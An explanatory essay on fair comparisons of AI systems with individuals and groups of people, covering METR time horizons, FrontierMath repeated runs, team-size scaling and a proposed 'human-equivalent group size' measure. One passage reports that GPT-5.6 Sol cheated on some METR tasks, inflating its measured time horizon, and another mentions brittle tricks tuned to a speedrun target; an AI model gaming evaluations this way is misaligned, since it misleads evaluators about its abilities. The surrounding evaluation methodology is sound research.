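A tenfold change in the human cost moves Opus 4.8's crossing point by a factor of 120, and at the lowest cost the two models' order reverses. The speedrun's maintainer would have accepted only about 60% of Opus 4.8's speed-up and 50% of GPT-5.5's, because some of the changes were brittle tricks tuned to the exact target. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* notes that METR didn't test Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or Opus 5, and companies have released stronger models since.

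The best time to switch from AI to people comes before the crossing point. Suppose people gain 1% for every $2,500, and an agent's percentage gain is the square root of its spending in thousands of dollars. They draw level at $6,250, when each has gained 2.5%. But the agent's returns diminish, and after about $1,560 another dollar buys a smaller gain from the agent than from people, so that is the best time to switch. By then the agent has gained 1.25%, which would have cost $3,125 in wages, so using it has saved the buyer about $1,560.

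### Tasks that take people a week

METR's best-known measure, the 50% time horizon, uses human working time as a scale of difficulty. People attempt a set of mostly software tasks, and METR averages the times of those who succeed. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, on which it is predicted to succeed half the time. The model usually finishes several times faster than a person.

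In November 2026 METR added longer and more open-ended tasks, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length, the time horizon, doubles about every 3.6 months. GPT-5's time horizon in August 2025 was about two hours and 17 minutes. This suggests that the 2024 crossing point on RE-Bench is badly out of date, though a time horizon doesn't measure how much further people would get with a larger budget.

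The people METR timed had never seen the projects before, so METR compares them to new hires or freelancers. Someone who knew the code would often be much faster. METR also leaves failed attempts out of the average time, which makes a task look shorter than it is if many people gave up. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that counting the failures would raise the horizons by 28% to 47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, so the trend is much more reliable than any one horizon.

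Equal increases in the time a task takes people don't always make it equally harder for AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two minutes. Going from three minutes to 30 therefore adds much less difficulty for a model than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

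Motivation can matter even more. *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* looks for the task length at which a model and METR's testers do equally well. Claude had roughly caught up with the testers, so their performance curves met only at the length in the title, which is more than 800,000 years. METR has acknowledged that its testers had fairly weak incentives. If well-motivated people could do about twice as well on the longest tasks, Claude Opus 4.5's crossing point would be 35.9 minutes, yet the estimated date at which AI reaches the human level moved only from early to late 2026. The crossing point of two nearly parallel curves is very unstable, so an evaluator should publish the curves as well. Agents can need encouragement too. In the NanoGPT test they often stopped early, so METR's software kept prompting them to continue.

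People and machines also have to follow the same rules. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on some tasks in June 2026. The model's time horizon was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if METR excluded those runs, and more than 270 hours if cheating counted as success. METR didn't regard any of these as a robust measurement. At the time, only five of METR's 228 tasks took people 16 hours or more.

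There is also a dispute over how much of this carries over to real work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares extrapolations of METR's chart with data from inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Results on METR's newer tasks partly support this criticism. METR's staff found none of the AI evaluations that models designed useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Although a week-long horizon on tasks with a clear right answer is strong evidence of ability at such tasks, it is weak evidence of research judgement.

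Budget curves can also compare people who have different tools. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that gave people eight hours to speed up a training program and randomly assigned them either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. The people with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the other group's eight-hour result. The pilot had no group without AI, which makes sense if the aim is to measure what a newer model adds for researchers who already use one.

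### Thirty-two runs of one model

Evaluators can also use a budget for repeated attempts. Pass@k is the share of problems that a system solves at least once in k attempts. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025) reports 32 runs of GPT-5 on 290 FrontierMath problems. The last column shows the nominal-group formula's prediction if the runs were independent and all the problems equally hard.

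| Runs | Solved at least once | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29% | 29% |
| 2 | 35% | 50% |
| 4 | 39% | 75% |
| 8 | 43% | 94% |
| 16 | 45% | 99.6% |
| 32 | 46% | almost 100% |

Each doubling helped less than the one before, with gains of 5.4, 4.5, 3.3, 2.1 and 1.5 percentage points. Epoch AI extrapolated from these gains and guessed that GPT-5 would never pass 50%. As a check, it ran GPT-5 another 100 times on each of ten unsolved problems, and all of these runs failed.

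That doesn't prove the problems were impossible for GPT-5. If a solution needs ten steps and the model gets each one right half the time, it succeeds on average once in 1,024 attempts and needs about 709 attempts for an even chance of succeeding at least once. But the difference between never succeeding and succeeding once in a thousand attempts may not matter to someone who needs an answer today.

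GPT-5's 32 runs solved fewer problems than the formula predicts for two independent attempts, because some problems are harder than others and a model tends to get stuck in the same places each time. Other models added less than one might hope, since all of Epoch's runs of every model together solved only 165 problems, or 57%. GPT-5's 32 runs solved only one problem that no other group of runs had solved. ChatGPT Agent solved 14 such problems, more than another 16 runs added, probably because it was the only one that could search the web.

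The eight human teams at MIT seemed to have only slightly more varied blind spots than eight runs of GPT-5, and the difference could be chance because the teams worked on only 23 problems. The teams averaged 19% and had a pooled score of 35%, which is what about 2.0 independent teams would achieve. The eight GPT-5 runs were worth about 1.6 independent runs. The teams were also more alike than the specialists who wrote FrontierMath, who could solve nearly all of it between them.

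Comparing 32 runs of an AI system with 32 people favors the people if they have different specialties, and it would also cost far more. Comparing the runs with one person who tries 32 times isn't equal either, since that person remembers the earlier failures. The fairest number of attempts depends on who checks the answers. A computer can check a formal proof, so a mathematician loses only money if the first 31 attempts fail, but a patient can't try 32 diagnoses. Evaluators also have to rule out lucky guesses. On a test with four choices per question, 32 random guesses would include the right answer 99.99% of the time, but FrontierMath's answers are mostly large numbers or complicated expressions that are nearly impossible to guess.

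### How much do a thousand workers add?

Workers can also divide a project instead of each attempting all of it. A common model treats N people working in parallel as N^a effective workers, where a is below 1 because people duplicate each other's work and spend time coordinating. If a is 0.5, a hundred people make as much progress as ten would without these losses.

Suppose a laboratory has 100 researchers, and a company can run 100,000 copies of an AI system, each exactly as good as one researcher. The company has a thousand times as many workers, so its advantage is 1,000^a.

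| a | Laboratory's effective workers | Company's effective workers | Company's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 4 | 32 | 8 times |
| 0.5 | 10 | 316 | 32 times |
| 0.7 | 25 | 3,162 | 126 times |
| 0.9 | 63 | 31,623 | 501 times |

The result depends on *a*, and estimates of it are weak. The direct way to estimate *a* is to compare teams of different sizes. If a team of 40 makes twice as much progress as a team of ten, then *a* is log 2/log 4, or 0.5. But Laughlin's groups of five did no better than groups of three, which would make *a* equal to zero over that range, and nobody knows whether either figure would hold for 100,000 workers. Headcount is also misleading when people contribute very unequally. In the NanoGPT speedrun, ten of the 38 contributors produced 90% of the total speed-up.

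Economists also try to infer a from the history of a field, using models like one that Charles Jones published in 1995:

growth rate of technology = R^a × A^−β

Here R is the number of researchers, A is the level of technology, and β measures how much harder progress gets as technology improves. If technology grows at a constant rate, then a times the growth rate of R must equal β times the growth rate of A. Suppose the number of researchers grows by 4% a year and technology by 2%. Then a = 1 with β = 2 fits as well as a = 0.5 with β = 1. The historical record therefore determines the ratio of a to β, but not a itself.

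Even a good estimate of a for people might not apply to AI. Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, which would lower a, but they can also share information instantly and without meetings, which would raise it. The formula also assumes that more workers always help. If a tenth of a project must be done one step at a time, adding workers can't make it go more than ten times as fast.

Experiments can be another bottleneck, since extra researchers help little if they are all waiting for computers. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that extra AI labour has already roughly doubled the speed of AI research without running into this limit. He takes this as evidence against the strictest views of the bottleneck, but thinks the bottleneck could still slow progress later.

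### Falling prices and the cost of education

An equal-cost comparison goes out of date quickly. In September 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the price of a given AI benchmark score had been falling about 13-fold a year, or by half roughly every three months. If an AI system and a human team do equally well today for $1,000 each, then at that rate an AI system that does as well a year from now should cost about $77, while the human team will probably cost slightly more than $1,000.

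How much this changes the result depends on the shape of the budget curve. Thirteen times as many attempts would have raised GPT-5's score on FrontierMath from 29% to about 44%. If a is 0.5, thirteen times as many workers do only 3.6 times as much. Other costs may not fall as fast as the price of the AI. Experiments made up 70% to 90% of the cost of most of METR's NanoGPT runs. If experiments make up 80% of the cost of a $10,000 run and only the AI gets 13 times cheaper, the run still costs about $8,150. An evaluator should therefore publish the date and the quantities behind the total, including the hours worked, the amount of text the model processed and the computing time for experiments, so that anyone can recalculate the comparison at new prices.

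For someone choosing between a person and a model for next week's work, the budget usually shouldn't include the cost of educating the person or training the model, because that money is already spent. Wages and prices also recover some of it, so adding the full cost would count part of it twice. Both costs can also be small when spread over enough work. A $300,000 education adds less than $4 an hour over a 40-year career, and a $1 billion training run adds ten cents per task if the model does ten billion tasks.

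Training belongs in the budget if its purpose was to win the comparison. A company might spend $10 million preparing a model for one contest and then report that it won with $50 of computing, which is misleading unless the model can do much else with what it learned. METR couldn't rule out something like this on NanoGPT, because OpenAI and Anthropic haven't disclosed whether they train their models on it. Training also belongs in any comparison of how efficiently people and machines learn. Rainbow's 926 hours of practice per Atari game matter a lot to someone who wants a machine that can learn a new game in an afternoon, though not to someone who only wants a high score.

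## How can collective human and AI performance be compared on fair terms?

Many evaluators publish too little about the people they tested for anyone to judge whether a comparison was fair. *HumanVQA* (2026) includes an audit of 101 benchmarks for AI systems that work with images. Only 49 had a human baseline, and only one of those stated a time limit for the people. Researchers also seem to have no agreed procedure for comparing an AI system with groups of people, although they have published most of the parts. The procedure proposed below combines them.

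### Fixing the terms beforehand

The evaluator publishes the objective, the scoring rule, the budgets and the kinds of human group before anyone attempts a task. Three budgets, four kinds of group and two statistics allow 24 comparisons, and an evaluator who chooses among them afterwards can probably find one that makes the system look superhuman. The tasks should stay secret until the test. Burnell and colleagues recommend this so that no system has seen the answers in training, and they also want an independent auditor to check the tasks and the results.

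*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological abilities, covers much of what the evaluator should publish about the human participants. This includes how many took part, their qualifications, how the evaluator recruited them and what resources they could use. An evaluator who summarises the human and AI scores with different statistics has to justify the choice. If there is no human baseline, the evaluator has to explain why and give another reference point, such as expert judgement.

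### Matching people with AI systems

People and AI systems can both work alone, separately in parallel, or together. Each row of the table pairs similar ways of working.

| People | AI system |
|---|---|
| One person working alone | One run |
| A nominal group, with a stated rule for combining answers | Several separate runs, with the same rule |
| An interacting group | Several AI agents working together |
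| An institution with its usual staff, tools and checks | The system with the same tools and data |

Cui and Yasseri (2024) point out in *AI-enhanced collective intelligence* that researchers often confuse the combined judgement of independent people with what people achieve by collaborating. The rule for combining answers also affects the comparison. If a computer picks the best of ten AI runs while a committee votes on ten human answers, the comparison partly measures the difference between picking and voting.

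Nominal groups take little work to study. An evaluator can form about 848 million different groups of ten from 40 people who worked alone, then score a random sample of them. *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels* (Resnick, Kong and colleagues, 2021) forms panels this way from judgements that people made separately. Groups formed this way share members, so they provide less evidence than separate groups would. Each interacting group has to do the task together, so twenty teams of 100 people working for a month would take 2,000 person-months. Tests of very large teams will therefore probably remain rare.

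Repeating each comparison at several budgets shows how each side's performance changes with budget. The evaluator then ranks the human groups by their scores at the same budget and names the strongest group that the system beats and the weakest that beats it. Both results need a date and a margin of error. Burnell and colleagues note that AI scores can vary widely between runs of the same task, and that a test may fail to isolate the ability it is supposed to measure. Team scores also depend on which people happen to be grouped together.

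### Human-equivalent group size

For a stated kind of group and a budget b, the human-equivalent group size is

G(b) = the smallest n for which H(n, b) ≥ A(b)

Here A(b) is the system's average score with budget b, and H(n, b) is the average score of human groups of n people with the same budget. If no tested group matches the system, the evaluator can report only that the matching group size is larger than any tested.

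This extends what Resnick and colleagues call "rater equivalence", the smallest number of independent human raters whose combined judgement scores as well as a program's. They calculated it for three published cases. A program that detects personal attacks in Wikipedia comments was equivalent to 7.63 raters. A program that predicted whether people would find news reports credible was equivalent to only 0.48, which means that asking one person about 48% of the reports and using the overall average for the rest would have scored as well. Reddit votes were equivalent to 2.39 raters at predicting which of two pictures people would prefer, although most of the pictures had hundreds or thousands of votes.

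The Reddit figure rises to 11.41 under a cruder rule that takes the share of raters who chose a picture as the probability that the next person will choose it. After a single vote, this rule assigns near certainty to the chosen picture, and the scoring method penalises overconfidence heavily. Combining the human answers poorly therefore made the same Reddit votes look almost five times as good.

Rater equivalence covers only people who judge separately. Human-equivalent group size also applies to teams, and it includes the budget because the equivalent group size can change completely with the time allowed.

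### An example with invented numbers

Suppose a delivery company wants to save fuel by planning better routes, and it tests two AI systems against teams of human planners. The figures in this table are invented and show the percentage of fuel saved.

| Planner | One hour | One day | One month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 person | 2 | 5 | 10 |
| Team of 3 | 4 | 8 | 14 |
| Team of 10 | 5 | 10 | 17 |
| Team of 40 | 5 | 12 | 19 |
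| Team of 100 | 4 | 13 | 20 |
| System A | 4 | 12 | 21 |
| System B | 11 | 12 | 14 |

System A equals three people at one hour and 40 at one day, and it outperforms every tested team at one month. System B outperforms every tested team at one hour but equals 40 people at one day and only three at one month. At one month, System B beats no group stronger than a single planner, and the weakest group that beats it is the team of ten.

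Averaged over the three budgets, both systems and the team of 100 save 12.3%. The headline "as good as 100 planners" would therefore be accurate for both systems, but the company couldn't use it to choose between them. System B is much better for rerouting vans after an accident, and System A is much better for redesigning the whole network.

The one-day result is also less precise than it looks, because adding planners improves the human score slowly. If System A's true saving could be one percentage point higher or lower, its human-equivalent group size could be anywhere from about 25 to 100. Resnick and colleagues measured the Wikipedia program's score precisely, but its rater equivalence likewise had a wide margin of error.

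The result also depends on whether the planners work together and whether the budget is time or money. If ten planners working separately are needed to save 4% in an hour, System A equals a nominal group of ten but an interacting group of three. The table sets a budget of elapsed time, and 40 planners cost 40 times as much per day as one, so a comparison at equal cost would need another table.

### With the system, without it, and the system alone

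A company that already has 40 planners may care more about how much the system would add to their work. Measuring this marginal contribution requires scoring the people without the system, the people with it, and the system alone. An experiment cited in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) shows why the system's score alone is necessary.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
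|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in pictures | 81% | 73% | 90% |

The AI made people more accurate at both tasks, but with the hotel reviews it would have done better alone. Anyone who measured only people with and without AI would have missed this.

Vaccaro and colleagues combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse by 0.23 than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI. The combination beat people alone by 0.46 standard deviations when people were better than the AI, but fell short of the AI alone by 0.54 when the AI was better. People made the final decision in more than 95% of the combinations. The researchers suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

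Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find the papers and extract the data. Across 1,955 results from 420 papers, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. Only 171 of those results included a score for the AI alone, and in these the combination did worse than whichever of the person or the AI scored higher alone, by 0.35 standard deviations. This comparison is slightly too strict because the higher scorer may have been lucky, but that alone is unlikely to explain a loss of this size. Combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of the task, although those studies may have differed in other ways.

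*Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2026) analysed 667 people's answers to questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. People alone got 55.5% right, OpenAI's GPT-4o got 71% and a small Llama model got 39%. People working with either model did better than people alone and better than that model alone. They improved even on questions the model couldn't answer by itself, so they weren't just copying its answers.

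One explanation is that these people could talk with the AI. Riedl and Weidmann also analysed an older experiment in which people received fixed advice. In that experiment, people with AI did worse than people alone on every question the AI got wrong. But both language models in the conversations are far weaker than current ones. As models improve, people will have fewer mistakes to correct and may find the remaining ones harder to recognise.

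Riedl and Weidmann also found that the people who did best alone were not always the best with AI. At least 38% of the variation in people's ability to work with AI was unrelated to their ability to work alone. An evaluator who recruits champions for the unaided test may therefore need different people for the test with AI.

The system may also add little because it has the same information as the people. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) notes that scientists and AI systems often rely on the same literature and data, so they are more likely to make the same errors. There is less evidence about adding AI to a large team or an institution than about adding it to one person. Even MASAI, the Swedish mammography trial, had no group in which AI worked alone.

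### Paying people to find systematic errors

A system can match a large group on average and still make mistakes that people can learn to predict, as KataGo did with rings of stones. The evaluator should therefore pay a motivated group to look for such mistakes. In the delivery example, the group could study half of the system's route plans and write down rules such as "it underestimates delays at bridges". The evaluator would then test the rules on the other half.

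Testing on new cases is essential because people see patterns in noise. If the group proposes twenty useless rules and each has a 5% chance of passing by luck, there is a 64% chance that at least one will pass. The group's pay should depend on how much its corrections improve the new plans. If the group can't improve them, the system is efficient, in Yudkowsky's sense, relative to that group with the time and tools it had.

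This test matters most when people have a reason to exploit the system. Resnick and colleagues warn of a "fixed environment fallacy", the assumption that the cases will stay the same after an organisation starts using a program. If a journal used an AI reviewer, for example, authors might tailor their papers to its known tendencies. A score from papers written before the journal adopted it would then overstate how well it worked.

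### What group size can't measure

Group size is a poor measure of insight. If a problem requires an idea that none of the planners can think of, hiring another thousand like them may not help. Measuring AI systems by equivalent group size can also exaggerate small differences between them. In the earlier example of averaged estimates, adding more people could never reduce the typical error below about 4.5 units. An AI system that was typically off by 4.6 units would equal about 70 of those people, while one that was typically off by 4.4 would beat a group of any size.

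The evaluator should publish the group size with the scores and say who was in the groups. For problems that depend on insight, choosing people with different expertise or giving them more time may be more useful than adding more people.

When the human baseline is an institution, there may be only one to test, as with the National Hurricane Center. The margin of error then reflects only the uncertainty from the choice of cases.

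An evaluator also can't simply average group sizes across subjects. Suppose a system performs as well as 40 people at route planning and as well as one person at negotiation. The arithmetic mean is 20.5 and the geometric mean is 6.3, but a group of either size might be much worse than the system at planning and much better at negotiation. Any total needs a weight for each subject, just as Legg and Hutter's average needs a weight for each environment. Burnell and colleagues avoid the problem by publishing a separate result for each ability.

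### Fewer people work without AI

Human baselines that exclude AI are becoming harder to measure. METR (2026) found this when it repeated a study of experienced open-source programmers. In the first study, in early 2025, the programmers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI. In the second, which began in August 2025, programmers again chose their own tasks, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one.

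This time, more programmers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had held back some tasks for the same reason, and one participant finished none of the tasks that METR had told them to do without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made the problem worse. The programmers who returned from the first study took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and the new ones 4% less, but neither result was statistically significant.

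METR thinks the true savings were probably larger, because the programmers held back the tasks on which they expected AI to help most. Suppose AI saves a programmer 10% of the time on half of their tasks and 60% on the other half. If they submit only the first half, the study finds a saving of 10%, although the true average is 35%.

Higher pay and shorter experiments might persuade more people to take part, and giving everyone the same tasks would stop them from choosing their own. METR also considered making each programmer work entirely with or entirely without AI, but then even more might refuse to take part. None of these changes would help if people lose the skills they no longer practise. One programmer compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to Uber. An unaided baseline measured in 2030 might therefore be lower than one measured in 2020, which would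 make AI look better even if it had not improved.

Evaluators can keep dated records of what people achieve without AI while people who work without it are still available. They can also use people with a named older system as the baseline, as METR's pilot did with Opus 4.6. The claim is then "better than people with Opus 4.6", which is narrower but much easier to test. Where people and AI systems already contribute to the same result, as in market prices, it may be impossible to isolate even that baseline.

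### Testing above the human range

Some tests can no longer measure the limits of AI systems because the systems can do nearly every task in them. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* (2026) reports a time horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with an upper confidence limit of 60 hours. The model could reliably do all but about a dozen of METR's tasks, so too few hard tasks remained to find its limit. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described even an expanded set of tasks as nearly saturated. METR has since added longer tasks, but a time horizon depends on how long tasks take people, which is undefined for tasks that no person can finish.

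Other objectives have no such limit. A company can measure fuel savings larger than any human planner has achieved, and a computer can check a proof that no mathematician could have found. Comparison is harder when people have to judge an answer and can't tell whether it is right.

In these cases, people may still be able to spot a contradiction. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, look for questions whose true answers must be related in a known way. For instance, Argentina can't win the World Cup without surviving the group stage. If a forecaster gives winning a higher probability than surviving, people can tell that at least one of the two probabilities is wrong without knowing the true ones.

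Fluri and colleagues tested the chess engine Leela Chess Zero on hundreds of thousands of positions. Leela rates each position from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win). The researchers changed positions in ways that should have left the rating almost the same and counted how often it shifted.

| Change to the position | Rating moved by more than 0.1 | By more than 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Rotating or reflecting a board without pawns | 6.1% | 0.09% |
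| Playing the move Leela recommended | 2.6% | 0.03% |
| Playing the only legal move | 0.4% | 0.01% |
| Swapping the two players' positions | 0.07% | Under 0.01% |

In one position, the move Leela recommended cut its estimated chance of winning from 68% to zero. A novice can recognise that something is wrong, even though Leela would beat any human champion. Large errors were rare, but an algorithm that searched for them found up to nine times as many as random sampling. A group looking for systematic errors should therefore have access to such search tools.

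*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir et al., 2024) measures a forecaster's inconsistency by how much money a trader could be sure of making from it. Suppose a forecaster gives each of two rival candidates a 60% chance of winning, and will pay 60 cents for a contract that returns $1 if that candidate wins. A trader who sells the forecaster both contracts receives $1.20 and pays out at most $1, so the profit is at least 20 cents whoever wins. Some of the paper's consistency checks had a correlation above 0.9 with accuracy across the language models tested, while others were nearly useless as a guide to accuracy.

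Consistency doesn't prove accuracy, though. A forecaster who is certain of one detailed imaginary future can pass every logical check and still be wrong about everything. Paleka and colleagues also built a forecaster that corrected its own contradictions. It did better on the checks they had designed it to pass, but not on other checks, and its forecasts became no more accurate. A check may stop being a useful sign of accuracy if developers train their systems to pass it.

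Xu, Walder and Xu (2021), in *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers*, try to compare accuracy directly when nobody knows the true answers. Their method starts from how often people agree. Two people agree whenever both are right, so they must agree at least as often as they are both right. If one person being right doesn't make the other less likely to be right, the chance that both are right is at least the product of their accuracies. For people who are equally accurate, this gives

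human accuracy ≤ √(how often two people agree)

Xu and colleagues applied this to a test in which five people judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Pairs of people agreed about 77% of the time, so the average person's accuracy could be at most about 88%. A program called SemBERT agreed with the group's combined answer 91.9% of the time. Xu and colleagues assumed that, when the group is wrong, the program is more likely to be right than to make the same mistake. If so, the program's true accuracy is at least as high as its agreement with the group. They therefore concluded, with more than 99.9% confidence, that SemBERT was better than the average person in the group. The method can't show that SemBERT was better than the group's combined answer, because it uses that answer to score the program.

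The assumption about mistakes is the weak point. In an example from Resnick and colleagues, human answers are right 90% of the time. A perfect program would agree with them 90% of the time, but so would a program that repeats every human mistake, makes as many new ones, and is therefore right only 80% of the time. Xu and colleagues' assumption rules out the second program, but a system that learned from human answers might well resemble it. Xu and colleagues checked their assumptions on pictures for which a computer supplied the true answer, the most common colour or shape, and they recommend collecting at least a small set of true answers for any real task.
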